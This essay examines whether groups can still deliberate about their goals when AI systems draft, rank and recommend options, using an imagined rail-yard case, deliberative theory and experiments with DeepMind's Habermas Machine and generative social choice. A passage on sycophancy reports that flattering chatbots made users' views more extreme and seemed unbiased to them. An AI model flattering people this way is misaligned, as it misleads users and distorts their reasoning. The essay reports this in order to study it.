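# Whether people can still deliberate together about goals when AI systems propose and rank the options

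## What it means to deliberate together about ends, and where AI comes in

In collective deliberation, members of a group settle a question by giving one another reasons. Much of it concerns means, such as which contractor, drug or bus route to choose. Some of it concerns ends, the things a group aims at for their own sake or as standing goals. Citizens' assemblies, town councils and clinical teams deliberate about both, and they can now hand part of the work to an AI system that drafts and ranks options and recommends one. People who study this disagree about what is then left for the group to do. Some think AI lets far more people deliberate than before. Others think it leaves people approving whatever the system shows them. Still others accept the arrangement as long as people choose the goals and machines find ways of reaching them.

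An imaginary town owns a disused rail yard, and the council asks residents what it should be for. About two thousand people send in written comments, and sixty residents, drawn by lot, meet over three weekends to discuss them. An AI system sorts the comments, drafts six proposals and ranks them by the share of residents it predicts will support each. Flats with a strip of park rank first. On the first Saturday, a woman who runs a youth club says the town has nowhere teenagers can go in the evening without spending money. None of the six proposals deals with that. If the sixty then vote for the flats, it is not obvious whether they have decided what the yard is for or only picked from a list.

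### Reasoning about ends

Aristotle says in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we deliberate about what promotes our ends, not about the ends themselves. A doctor does not deliberate about whether to heal, nor a statesman about whether to produce law and order. Taken at face value, this means the sixty residents have nothing to deliberate about until someone gives them a goal.

Most modern scholars do not take at face value Aristotle's statement that we deliberate about means, not ends. The Greek phrase that translators often render as "means" is literally closer to "things toward the end", and Wiggins (1980), in *Deliberation and Practical Reason*, finds two relations in it. Some things cause a result that is already fixed, as a cloak keeps someone warm. Others are part of the end itself. Clearing contaminated soil helps bring about a park, while a lawn where people sit on summer evenings is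 part of what having a park consists in. On this reading, Aristotle leaves room for deliberation about what would count as a good park.

Cammack (2013), in *Aristotle's Denial of Deliberation about Ends*, argues that Aristotle meant it literally when he said we do not deliberate about ends. If deciding what counts as the end were one of the "things toward the end", she argues, his repeated distinction between the two would be empty. He uses other verbs for reflecting on ends ("consider", "examine", "define") and keeps "deliberate" for practical matters that the deliberator has the power to change. On her reading, nature sets our ultimate ends, so we can reason about them but do not choose them. This dispute matters less for a residents' panel, because what a town does with its own land is plainly within its power, and Cammack notes that in the *Politics* "deliberate" refers mainly to decisions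 by assemblies and councils.

The modern argument for reasoning about ends, most associated with the philosophers Aurel Kolnai, David Wiggins and Henry Richardson, does not depend on Aristotle. It begins from the fact that most ends are vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* observes that people want to succeed in their careers and be loyal to their friends without being clear what either requires of them. Until they make such an end more definite, they cannot look for means to it or rank outcomes by how well they serve it. Making it more definite is called specification. For example, a council specifies "a fair city" when it settles on "no household pays over a third of its income in rent".

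This matters for any ranked list. The system in the rail yard case ranks proposals by predicted support, which answers the question "what should the yard be for?" only if the right use is whatever most residents would say yes to. That is itself a contestable specification, and it became part of the process without any of the sixty arguing for it.

Richardson (1994), in *Specifying ends*, distinguishes specification from two more familiar kinds of reasoning, deduction and the search for means. "The yard should serve young people" does not entail "the yard should have a covered space open until ten", because the ends and norms people start from need not hold for every possible act. Nor is the covered space a means that causes the yard to serve young people, since providing it is one form that serving them can take.

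Richardson argues that a person's other ends keep a specification from being arbitrary, which was already the theme of his dissertation, *Rational Deliberation of Ends*. A way of making one goal definite may fit those other ends or clash with them, which gives a reasoner a reason to choose or reject it. Richardson's Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Moral Reasoning* (2003), contrasts this with the Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick's view that people can rationally resolve a conflict between two considerations only by appeal to a third that is more general and better supported than either. If Sidgwick is right, deliberators need a common scale. The entry calls two options "deliberatively commensurable" when a single dimension of value can represent, before anyone chooses, the force of everything that bears on the choice. Richardson's alternative, which he draws partly from John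 Rawls, is to revise general principles in the light of particular judgments and vice versa, and to "prune and adjust" one's commitments until they support one another.

Suppose the residents care about homes and open ground, and a scoring system gives the flats 9 for homes and 2 for open ground, and a park 1 for homes and 9 for open ground. If *w* is the weight on homes and 1 − *w* is the weight on open ground, the flats score 7*w* + 2 and the park scores 9 − 8*w*. At a weight of 0.6, the flats win by 6.2 to 4.2. At 0.4, the park wins by 5.8 to 4.8. The order flips at about 0.47, and arithmetic can't determine the right value of *w*.

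Now suppose the residents talk instead. Somebody asks why the homes have to go on this site. Another resident answers that young families are leaving town, and a third points out that the council owns two car parks near the school that would hold as many flats. When her neighbours press her, the youth worker says she does not need open ground, only a place with a roof and lights where nobody has to buy anything. Both goals have changed, and most of the conflict the weights were meant to settle has gone. Richardson describes such competing considerations as "not so much compared as transformed".

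Followers of David Hume doubt that this is reasoning. They hold that reason finds the means to ends that come from desire. Deliberation about ends has no straightforward criteria of success, according to the entry on practical reason, and this encourages the assumption, widespread in the social sciences, that final ends are not open to deliberation. Richardson grants that showing we can deliberate about ends might settle only a question of words, since it leaves open whether changing them in that way is rational. A Humean can also explain much of what the residents did, because one may criticise a desire by pointing to other desires that it would frustrate. But this works only on desires definite enough to conflict with one another, and the youth worker's desire was not that definite until she had to answer questions about it. So even a Humean has a use for specification, whether or not he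 considers it rational.

This step also matters in practice because it affects how much control people have. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. By that definition, a town that can no longer set or revise its goals has lost some of its control, even if those goals are achieved superbly.

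### Why the exchange of reasons matters

The group consists of separate people, though the discussion so far has treated it as a single reasoner. The residents revised their goals because they had to answer one another. Theories of deliberative democracy hold that collective decisions are politically legitimate when they come out of this kind of exchange, in which free and equal citizens reason together in public.

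Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), the German philosopher who did most to shape the tradition, came to it by criticising how modern states treat goals. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)*, he attacks two models of politics in his early essays. In "decisionism", leaders treat citizens' values as brute facts and either choose between them or add them up. In "technocracy", experts advise on the best route to growth, stability and security, and the question of which kind of growth people want, and why, drops out "by definitional fiat". Ranking the six proposals by predicted support comes close to decisionism, while ranking them by return on land would come close to technocracy. Habermas objects that both models leave public discussion with nothing to change. In his later work, he argues that a law is legitimate only if it could win the assent of all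 citizens in a legally organised process of discussion. He defends such a process both because it expresses the will of the community and because it leads to more rational results.

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen gives a more detailed model in *Deliberación y legitimidad democrática* (1989), the Spanish version of an early and influential essay. He divides deliberation into three stages: a group settles its agenda, members propose solutions and give reasons for them, and the group chooses. Anyone with the capacity to deliberate may raise issues and make or criticise proposals, and has an equal voice in the decision. Wealth and power make no difference to anyone's chance of contributing. Members look for reasons that will persuade everybody, and vote if they find none. Because their aims differ, one member's wanting something is not a sufficient reason for the others to agree to it.

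Cohen, writing long before current AI systems, held that members may reject a proposal that nobody has defended with acceptable reasons, even if somebody *could* have defended it. It is therefore not enough for a proposal to match citizens' preferences. An AI system might produce exactly the plan that the sixty residents would have reached after three weekends of argument, but on Cohen's view the plan would still lack something until people had argued for it. Amy Gutmann and Dennis Thompson, in *What Deliberative Democracy Means*, likewise put justification first, arguing that citizens and their representatives owe one another reasons for the laws they would impose.

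One reason to insist on deliberation, even if it leads to the same plan, is fairness and respect. In a later book, *Democratic Autonomy*, Richardson says that we should treat citizens as able to make up their own minds, and he thinks it "rickety" to rest democracy on a record of good decisions. Estlund (2005) replies in *What's So Rickety?* that choosing policies at random would be just as fair. A group's right to err also can't be defended in the same way as a person's. If a majority cuts taxes so deeply that city schools fail, for example, the pupils who suffer did not make the choice. Estlund concludes that the case for democratic deliberation must rest partly on its tendency, under favourable conditions, to produce better policies.

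I think Estlund wins this exchange, but

 he wins it on terms that suit me, an advocate of the AI system might say. If exchanging reasons matters because it finds better policies, then a machine that found better ones still would have a claim to replace it. Neither philosopher can rule this out from the start, since Richardson agrees that some decisions are better than others whatever procedure produced them. The best reply goes back to specification. Where part of the question is what "better" means for this town, nobody can check the machine's answer without doing some of the deliberating.

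### Five conditions

These theories suggest a working definition. Deliberation about ends is collaborative to the extent that it meets five conditions:

1. Anyone in the group can add an option or reject one.
2. Members answer one another's reasons.
3. The group's goals can change in the process.
4. Members have equal standing.
5. Members can trace the outcome to reasons they themselves hold.

In practice, a process can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. An opinion poll gives everyone equal standing but meets almost none of the other conditions. In a seminar with an overbearing chair, people may answer one another and even change their minds about what they want, but without anything like equal standing. The right to add an option also requires more than a comment box. The youth worker has that right only if her proposal gets the same treatment as the six on the list,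 including any costing and illustration they received.

Traceability is the easiest condition to weaken. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, a Carnegie Endowment article, Weinberg (2026) lists a clear link between deliberation and outcome among the tradition's central demands, and Cohen also wants members to be able to see that link. A software log could provide a link of sorts by showing, for example, that comment 1,312 raised the flats' score by a fraction of a point. But this only describes a calculation, and no resident would give it to a neighbour as a reason to build flats.

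Supporters and critics of AI mediation disagree about which of the five are essential. Someone who cares most about equal standing will be impressed by a system that takes in two thousand comments when a hall holds sixty people, but someone who thinks members must answer one another will object that the two thousand commenters said nothing to each other. Those who think people should choose the ends and machines the means need not worry much about who drafts the options, as long as the group can still revise the goals.

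### Four points of entry

AI can enter deliberation at four points: framing the question, proposing options, ranking them and recommending one. Systems often combine several of these, and the best-documented public uses are at the earlier points.

Framing settles what the group thinks it is discussing. If "What should the yard be for?" becomes "What mix of housing and green space should the yard have?", the youth worker is off topic before she speaks. Engaged California, a state programme for online deliberation, took the rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires as its first subject. Weinberg lists it among the users of tools that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to sort thousands of contributions into a map of themes, and argues that a subject this complex needs a kind of qualitative coding that only AI can do at scale. That may well be right, and without such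 tools nobody would read most of the comments together. But a theme map also partly frames the discussion. Officials will naturally ask what to do about each theme, and they may never ask about a worry that has no theme of its own.

The nearest real counterpart to the rail yard is in Fort Collins, Colorado, where the city used AI to analyse more than 4,000 long-form responses from residents on a bitterly contested land-use issue. Weinberg says a municipal government could not previously have analysed that many responses in such depth. This kind of analysis comes close to proposing options, since a heading such as "residents want housing with some open space" is already most of a proposal. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, a research system, does make proposals, drafting group statements from members' written opinions.

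A proposal built on a summary will omit whatever the summary omits. Weinberg gives a hypothetical case in which 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern its effect on one immigrant neighbourhood. A tool designed for overall accuracy might fold those comments into "community impact" or lose them. The group would then deliberate without seeing the commenters' objection, even though the tool had processed what they wrote.

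Ranking orders options by some measure, or decides which contributions people see first. Polis, an open-source tool, maps clusters of agreement across large groups, and organisers can use the map to bring widely shared statements to the top. Taiwan's vTaiwan process has used Polis to inform government action. Other measures give different orders. Another of Weinberg's hypothetical examples is a city forum about a homeless shelter, where software that maximises engagement might put an angry rant above a careful comment on the trade-offs. Software that ranks by relevance might bury a comment linking housing to environmental justice because it lacks the usual keywords. Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) write in *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, the introduction to a research handbook, that there is "no established science telling us what goal function to optimize for".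 Somebody therefore has to choose the measure, and voting theorists have long studied how much power comes with choosing the order, which they call agenda-setting.

Recommending goes beyond ranking because the system puts forward a single option to adopt. Public uses of AI for this are much harder to identify. In Weinberg's account, Engaged California and Fort Collins used AI to make sense of what residents had written, not to tell a government what to do. The handbook describes research that comes closer, including AI that helps fill in preferences people have only partly stated and AI that supports the delegation of votes. Turning a ranked list into a recommendation is technically trivial, since any list has a top option, but the change may matter a lot to residents. They can argue over six ordered proposals, whereas a recommendation invites them to simply accept or reject it, and some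 may give it more weight than its reasons deserve, which psychologists call automation bias. The youth worker would then have to not only propose something new but also persuade fifty-nine neighbours that the system was wrong, and its score would contain no argument for her to answer.

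## The view that AI mediation can widen deliberation

Supporters of AI mediation begin with the people whom deliberation usually leaves out. In the rail yard case, sixty residents argue over three weekends, while about two thousand can only submit comments. The commenters get no replies and don't have to respond to anyone else. The council could invite more people to the meetings, but then each would speak less. It could also hold a town-wide vote on the six proposals, but people could vote without thinking about the question for long.

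*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes what the political scientist James Fishkin calls a trilemma, a conflict between political equality (everyone's voice counts the same), inclusion (as many people as possible take part) and deliberation (people think the issue through). Large-scale voting secures equality and inclusion without deliberation. Online forums can offer inclusion and deliberation, but unequal access and organised interests undermine equality. In Fishkin's deliberative polls, a representative sample of people receive balanced briefings, discuss the issue in small groups and are then asked for their views again. These polls combine equality with deliberation, but are difficult to run for large groups.

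Large consultations without AI can work, but slowly. In the early 2000s, Americans began debating how to allocate donated kidneys. The existing rule was based on time on the waiting list and expected extra years of life, and some people objected that this might be unfair to the old. The dispute was partly about goals, since medical facts can't determine how to weigh a longer life against a longer wait. Public consultations and many rounds of feedback led to a new formula that weighed ten variables. According to Tessler and colleagues, the process took twenty years, and doctors and patient groups widely praised the result.

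Hélène Landemore, a political theorist at Yale, expressed the hope for faster and larger deliberation in the title of a 2023 essay, *Can AI bring deliberative democracy to the masses?* Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, note that only about 8 to 13 per cent of the people invited to a citizens' assembly typically accept, and that most people will never be invited. They cite Landemore for the idea that AI could let far more people take part. On this view, towns settle for a panel of sixty because nobody can facilitate a discussion among two thousand.

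Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, a paper addressed to machine-learning researchers, add that language models could lower the cost of including more people. A citizens' assembly usually has between 50 and 200 members, and events on this scale need trained facilitators, a venue and pay for those who attend. They describe the usual choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". Language models can summarise thousands of contributions, keep a discussion civil and prompt people to reflect. Adding a participant then takes a little computing instead of a facilitator's time, and the price of computing for a task of given quality has been falling roughly tenfold a year. They also cite an experiment by Argyle and colleagues (2023), in which a language model suggested rewordings to people arguing across party lines. Mutual understanding improved,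 and the participants' views on policy did not shift.

### How the Habermas Machine works

The Habermas Machine is the best-tested attempt to widen deliberation through AI mediation. Its designers modelled it on a "caucus mediator", who meets each party to a dispute privately and then proposes a text they might all accept. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tried it on small groups, typically of five, in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*.

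Suppose five residents discuss whether the rail yard should become housing. Each spends five minutes privately writing an opinion, with reasons. A language model, called the generative model, uses all five opinions to draft possible group statements, say 32 of them (the 2024 experiments used 16). One draft might support housing because young families are leaving, while another might support it only if part of the site stays open to everyone.

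A second language model, the personalised reward model, takes one resident's opinion together with one draft and produces a score for how far that resident would agree with it. The same model serves everybody, and its scores are personal because it reads a different opinion each time. The developers trained it on rankings that earlier participants had given, which they broke down into pairs. If *r*(*a*) and *r*(*b*) are a resident's scores for drafts *a* and *b*, the standard formula for such training, the Bradley–Terry model, gives the probability that the resident prefers *a* as

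1 / (1 + e^−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*))).

Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a one-point lead gives about 73 per cent. Sorting the scores produces a predicted ballot for each resident.

From here on, the system uses only the order of the drafts on each ballot. A predecessor from 2022 instead combined predictions of how strong each person's preferences were. One version counted everyone equally, and another counted only the most dissatisfied member. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues prefer rankings because one person's strength of feeling may not be comparable with another's, and because people could gain influence by exaggerating theirs.

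The system picks a winner by applying a voting rule called the Schulze method to the predicted ballots. For each pair of drafts, the method counts how many members rank one above the other. A draft that beats each of the others head to head wins, but sometimes no draft does. For example, suppose nine residents rank three drafts, which call for homes, a park and an indoor hall. Four rank them homes, park, hall; three rank them hall, homes, park; and two rank them park, hall, homes. Homes then beats the park by 7 to 2, the park beats the hall by 6 to 3, and the hall beats homes by 5 to 4, so each draft loses to one of the others.

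The Schulze method resolves the circle by comparing chains of victories, rating each chain by its weakest victory. Homes beats the park, which beats the hall, and the weaker of those victories had 6 votes. The hall's best chain against homes is its direct victory, with 5 votes, so homes ranks above the hall. Homes also ranks above the park, with a best chain rated 7 against the park's 5, and therefore wins.

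The Schulze method suits machine-written options because it has a property called independence of clones. A language model that writes sixteen drafts may well produce several nearly identical ones. If members simply voted for their favourite, five supporters of housing might split 3 to 2 between two housing drafts and lose to four supporters of a hall. Under the Schulze method, each housing draft beats the hall 5 to 4 head to head, so one of them still wins.

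The system runs the simulated election several times to produce a handful of statements, and the residents cast their first votes by ranking them. The system then uses the Schulze method to pick a winner from their rankings, and each resident privately writes a critique of it. The generative model drafts revisions from the opinions, the winning statement and the critiques. These revisions go through the same simulated election and a second ranking by the residents. Finally, each resident chooses between the first winner and the revised one. The whole round takes about fifteen minutes per question.

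Members can therefore introduce something new twice, in their opinion and in their critique. The youth worker could write in her critique that the statement ignores teenagers, and the next drafts could address that. But she could not ask her neighbours why they had left teenagers out, and the system would already have rejected most of the drafts in a simulated election with no human voters.

### What the experiments found

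The team ran its experiments in 2023 with 5,734 participants from the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with people, it recruited 75 groups of six and made one member of each the mediator, with training and the promise of a bonus for every statement the group preferred to the machine's. Participants preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest lead over amateurs, although the machine took seconds and the people several minutes. The machine's statements were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed them more strongly when the researchers controlled for length. A separate panel of 155 raters found the machine's statements clearer and more informative, but found no significant difference in how fairly the two kinds of statement summarised the opinions or in whether they included the minority's view.

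In three further sets of groups, participants preferred the statement revised in response to their critiques over the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. People might like a text more after putting work into it, so Tessler and colleagues ran another experiment with 245 participants. Everyone wrote critiques, but the machine received them in only some cases, and groups ranked the statements higher in those cases.

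The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. According to their 2026 paper, the simulated election contributed most to producing statements that groups strongly endorsed. The system's success therefore depended less on writing good drafts than on predicting which drafts people would like. This is encouraging for people who want equal votes built into the design, and it also makes ranking the options the most influential step.

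The experiments also measured whether groups became less divided, using the share of members on one side of an issue minus the share on the other. A group split four to one scored 60 points. After mediation, the score rose by about eight points on average, equivalent to one dissenter joining the majority in one out of every five groups of five people. In one set of groups, the share in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent. However, participants reported no change of view in about 60 per cent of rounds, and said they had moved closer to the group in 30 per cent.

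For comparison, 372 other participants read and rated one another's opinions without any group statement, and they did not become less divided. This comparison is weaker than it sounds, because the participants could not question or answer the people whose opinions they read. The experiment shows that reading a mediated text brings people together more than reading unmediated opinions does, but it does not show how the machine compares with a conversation. The effect does not seem specific to AI, since in an exploratory analysis, views also converged in rounds where the human mediator's statement beat the machine's.

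To measure minorities' influence on the group statements, the team used software that turns a text into a list of numbers to place each opinion and statement on a line from "no" to "yes". It then estimated what mixture of minority and majority opinions would produce the group statement's position. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements and 0.36 after critiques. People's own views still shifted more often towards the majority, which grew in 29 to 32 per cent of rounds, while the minority grew in 20 to 26 per cent.

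This is good evidence that the system does not simply favor the larger side. But the evidence covers only positions for and against. If the youth worker thinks "Should the yard become housing?" is the wrong question, her view has no particular place on a scale from "no" to "yes", and a statement could leave it out without changing the minority's measured weight.

To get a more nationally representative sample, the team worked with the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies. The foundation recruited 200 people who matched the British population on age, gender, ethnicity, region and socioeconomic status. They met online for three weekly one-hour sessions and discussed nine questions. Agreement rose as before, and on some questions separate groups tended to shift in the same direction. Support for trying to reduce the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent,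 and support for making it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country rose from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit did not change. The researchers checked whether groups were following a slant in the machine's statements and found no sign of it. The assembly did not include expert testimony or fact-finding, which take up much of the time in ordinary citizens' assemblies.

Throughout, the researchers decided what people would discuss, and participants could change only the answers. A language model generated the questions from examples, and the team vetted them down to about 5,500. The experiments therefore show that people can reach and endorse a shared position through the machine, but they provide much less evidence about whether a group could use it to work out what it wants. Critics, including Volpe, object to the pursuit of agreement itself, and *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation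 with LLMs* (2026) summarises Volpe's argument.

### From five people to a town

The Habermas Machine ran on Chinchilla, a language model that DeepMind introduced in 2022. The generative model had 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, and the reward model had 1.4 billion. Models have improved enormously since, so the 2023 results don't show what such a system could do now. But general ability may not be all that matters. The team's specially trained Chinchilla outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer Google model that the team had only prompted to do the same job. The data and code are public, but no outside group appears to have published a replication.

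Supporters care most about scale, but the tested groups had at most five people commenting. A current model can read thousands of opinions at once. In their 2026 paper, Tessler and colleagues worry that at that scale, a system seeking everyone's endorsement might write short, bland statements. They also worry that nobody could easily check whether a statement really combined a thousand opinions.

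They suggest working in layers. A thousand residents would form a hundred virtual tables of ten. The machine would look for common ground at each table, then among ten tables at a time, and finally among the ten clusters, and residents could inspect the statements at every level. Nobody has yet shown that this works, and it could lose the views of a scattered minority. If 200 of the 2,000 rail yard commenters want an indoor place for teenagers and are spread evenly, each table of ten would have one of them. Their wish might get half a sentence in each table's statement and vanish at the next level.

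Participants' time is another limit. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI mediators save work for the mediator but very little for participants, who must still read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes having AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This goes well beyond what the Habermas Machine does and is hard to reconcile with the idea that members should answer one another's reasons.

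A British trial called Waves saves people's time in a more familiar way. Demos' *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* describes the think tank's work with its partners and Camden Council in London on adult social care. More than 1,200 residents answered a single question about what would matter most if they or a loved one needed care. Their answers to this question about ends set the priorities for a smaller group, 41 of the residents chosen at random to reflect the borough's population, who talked in three online sessions. When Demos wrote about the trial, the organisers were putting the resulting ideas to the wider public and planned to bring the smaller group back afterwards to reach conclusions. Unlike users of the Habermas Machine, the group's members spoke to each other, and several said they would have liked to see one another's faces in the audio-only parts.

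### Several statements instead of one

One way to protect the 200 commenters is to produce a short list, or slate, of statements for different parts of the population instead of a single statement. *Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) presents a process for doing this. Social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, usually takes the options as given. The Brexit ballot, for example, did not offer an intermediate arrangement, so voters could not choose one, however popular it might have been. Language models can write new options and use what people have said to estimate how they would rate those options.

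The process needs a model that can predict how well any statement captures a given person's view and write the statement that best suits some group of a given size. If there are *n* people and the slate has room for *k* statements, each statement should represent *n*/*k* people. The process looks for the statement that some group of *n*/*k* people would rate most highly, judging each candidate by the rating of the group's least satisfied member. It adds that statement to the slate, sets those people aside as represented, and repeats with the rest until the slate is full.

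Fish and colleagues prove that the result satisfies "balanced justified representation". This means one can divide people into equal-sized groups and match each group to a statement so that no large, cohesive group is ignored. More exactly, with *n* people and *k* statements, no set of at least *n*/*k* people would all rate the same other statement at or above some level while each rating their assigned statement below it.

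To outline the proof, suppose such a set of people existed, and consider the first member the process set aside. The whole set was still waiting just before that step, so the process could have chosen a statement that all of them rated at or above the level. It always chooses the statement whose lowest rating among the people it then sets aside is highest. Everyone set aside at that step, including this person, must therefore have rated the chosen statement at or above the level, which contradicts the assumption.

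With 2,000 commenters and ten statements, *n*/*k* is 200. If the 200 who want a place for teenagers agree closely enough, at least one of them must get a statement they like at least as much as their own. The guarantee doesn't cover groups smaller than *n*/*k*. In Weinberg's transit example, where 200 of 10,000 comments concerned one immigrant neighbourhood, the slate would need fifty statements for the guarantee to cover that group. Choosing *k* therefore means deciding, without a theorem to settle it, how small a group can be and still count.

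The guarantee also assumes that the model predicts and writes perfectly. Fish and colleagues tested how close GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, comes to that standard. On a scale from 0 to 6, its predictions of people's ratings were off by 0.93 on average. When two real ratings differed, it ranked them correctly 86.7 per cent of the time. It was poor at working out which people might agree on a statement, so the researchers used conventional clustering software for that.

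They then tried the whole process on abortion policy. A hundred Americans described their views at length, and the system produced five statements. A new sample of a hundred people rated the statements, and the researchers matched each statement to a fifth of the sample. Of the hundred, 84 said that their statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two of seven levels, and only one chose anything below "well". These ratings are high for such a divisive subject, but the theory may explain less of them than it seems to. Revel and Pénigaud point out that participants gave similar ratings to statements that a language model had written without the full procedure. A sequel, also called *Generative Social Choice* (2025), adapts the guarantee to statements with different costs, so that an opinion's share of the slate still reflects how common it is.

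A slate of statements leaves a group more to do than a single statement does. If the slate contains five statements about abortion, the people who hold them still have to argue, bargain or vote. This could help a town. The sixty residents would begin their first weekend with ten positions that real groups of neighbours hold, including the youth worker's, instead of six plans ranked by predicted popularity.

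### Systems that help people think for themselves

Supporters of AI mediation disagree about how much of a group's thinking AI should put into words. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland distinguish AI that discovers agreement among positions people have written from AI that generates statements of agreement. In their view, discovery helps people deliberate, while generation risks replacing deliberation. They cite the Habermas Machine approvingly as a way to find areas of agreement, but by their own distinction, both it and generative social choice count as generation. Polis is a clearer case of discovery because it picks out widely shared statements that participants wrote themselves.

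The distinction follows from four principles that Enríquez and colleagues propose for AI in democratic discussion. AI should preserve people's agency and autonomy, which rules out pushing them towards a conclusion or limiting their options without their knowledge. It should encourage mutual respect without suppressing real disagreement. It should promote equality and inclusion, such as by translating, using plainer language, and preventing a few participants from dominating. It should also add to active citizenship, not replace it. Enríquez and colleagues accept that this last principle limits efficiency. AI may save people the trouble of finding information, but not the slow work of understanding an opponent and perhaps changing their own minds, because the researchers think this work is what makes deliberation valuable.

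The AI reflector, proposed by Revel and Pénigaud, is one attempt to leave that work with people. A resident would write an answer to an open question. A language model would then ask her to clarify or justify it, and would give her facts, arguments and other people's experiences that counted against it. After many residents had revised their answers this way, a model would describe where they agreed, where their views could not be reconciled, and the reasons and feelings behind those views.

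Revel and Pénigaud judge AI mediation tools by two criteria. The mirror criterion is that citizens should be able to recognise themselves in a tool's picture of them. The reflective criterion is that people should first have considered what they want in the light of other people's conflicting values. An ordinary opinion poll is designed to meet only the mirror criterion. The Habermas Machine begins to meet the reflective one, because participants read a group statement and respond to it, but it still reduces each person's view to a row of predicted scores. Revel and Pénigaud would prefer to drop the scores because they can't show how a belief grew out of someone's experience, though they admit that the summary would then be even harder to check.

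AI mediation is attractive for deliberation about ends because it can start from an open question. Revel and Pénigaud observe that citizens' assemblies tend to inherit their questions from whoever organises them, and have so far struggled to redefine them. If the town asked residents what was missing from their lives there, the youth worker's point would be an answer rather than a digression. In their comparison of methods, Revel and Pénigaud list the framing in an AI reflector as "none". This understates the framing, because somebody still writes the opening question, and a model that chooses the follow-up questions has many chances to steer. For example, it might ask the youth worker about opening hours but never about money.

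They make more modest claims about what happens between people. They say citizens' assemblies are "the clear winner" on collective agency because members form bonds and take responsibility for their proposals together, whereas people who each talk to a machine do not become a group. Commenting on the Habermas Machine's name, they say that merely adding statements together is no substitute for deliberation. The AI reflector they describe is still a design, though researchers have begun to test systems that question people in this way.

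### What supporters concede

Proponents of AI mediation do not claim to have solved its technical problems, the most basic of which is opacity. Tessler and colleagues wrote in 2026 that because language models do not follow fixed rules, it is hard to be sure that a group statement faithfully reflects what members wrote. The reward model may also predict some people's preferences less well than others', especially if they write in non-standard English or another language. Every ballot would then count equally in the election, even though the model had filled in some of them wrongly. One suggested remedy is to show people their predicted rankings and let them make corrections. That seems workable for five people and sixteen drafts, but it would be a lot of work for two thousand commenters.

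Relying too much on AI is a danger even if its predictions are right. Enríquez and colleagues warn that people who let a language model form their opinions may end up with less coherent preferences and reason less well by themselves. They recommend that AI help be optional, that people check what it writes, and that it offer several options, since a single recommendation could anchor the discussion. They think that if a machine produced agreement without human deliberation, people would miss the civic learning that makes agreement valuable.

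Sycophancy, the tendency of language models to tell users what they want to hear, is a particular problem for systems that talk to people one at a time. In experiments that Enríquez and colleagues describe, flattering chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain. Participants thought a chatbot that agreed with them was unbiased and one that disagreed was biased, although both were equally slanted, in opposite directions. User satisfaction is therefore a poor test of an AI reflector, because people might like a bad one more than a good one.

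Supporters are most cautious about binding decisions. In *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, Lazar and Manuali (2024) argue that people with conflicting interests and values need fair and transparent decision procedures, and that language models should be kept out of them. They see a role for the models in the informal public sphere, where citizens look for information, form groups and hold leaders to account. Enríquez and colleagues adopt the same limit. Revel and Pénigaud say that an AI summary of public opinion should guide decisions but never be binding, because people can see how a ballot counts but cannot hold a language model responsible for its output. They fear that obeying a supposedly wiser machine would amount to what the philosopher Cristina Lafont calls blind deference, in which people accept decisions without being able to check or influence the reasons for them.

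Tessler and colleagues likewise describe the Habermas Machine's statements as proposals, which people may criticise, change or reject. They do not know whether participants would still write in good faith if the result mattered, or whether some would learn to misstate their opinions to pull the group statement their way. The participants in 2023 had little reason to do this because no policy depended on what they wrote, whereas a resident whose windows will face the new flats has a strong reason to.

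## The view that AI mediation displaces shared reasoning

Critics of AI mediation can accept most of the experimental results and still object that it reduces discussion among people. Once a system has compared a group's opinions, drafted compromises and discarded most of them, the members have less to say to one another. Some theories of democracy hold that a decision belongs to a group because its members talked it through together.

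### Deferring blindly

Cristina Lafont worked out the main argument in her book *Democracy without Shortcuts*, a few years before the Habermas Machine. She argues that citizens govern themselves when, after thinking about the laws they must obey, they can endorse them as at least reasonable. In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020), a reply to her critics, she explains that politics therefore differs from science. Scientists can get to the truth faster by ignoring views that earlier work has refuted, but citizens who make a law impose it on people with an equal right to make law, and they owe those people an answer even if they think them plainly wrong.

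Her example is a mother who forbids her son to text while driving. She has to answer his objections, however silly she finds them, if he is to accept the rule for himself and not merely obey it. Answering them also means she may have to give up her own view. If she had forbidden a vegan diet instead, she might have lost the argument.

Lafont rejects shortcuts that skip this exchange in the hope of reaching good decisions sooner. Such shortcuts require citizens to defer blindly, and she distinguishes three senses of "blind." Deference is politically blind when citizens have no reason to expect the decision to match the one they would have made themselves, given time and the relevant information, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. It is reflectively blind when they have no reason of any kind to trust the decision-maker, and informationally blind when they know nothing about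 the issue.

Lafont objects only to political blindness. A voter who knows nothing about pension law can still keep some control by following a party whose values she shares. But she may have no idea whether a panel of economists shares her values, even if she has excellent reasons to think them wise.

Suppose a resident supports the flats on the rail yard because they came first on the list. The list shows predicted support across the town, not what she would conclude herself, so her deference is politically blind. The Habermas Machine is a harder case, because its reward model predicts each member's ranking from that member's own opinion. If it predicts accurately enough and the group is not too divided, a member has some reason to expect the winning statement to suit her, and the machine would pass Lafont's test.

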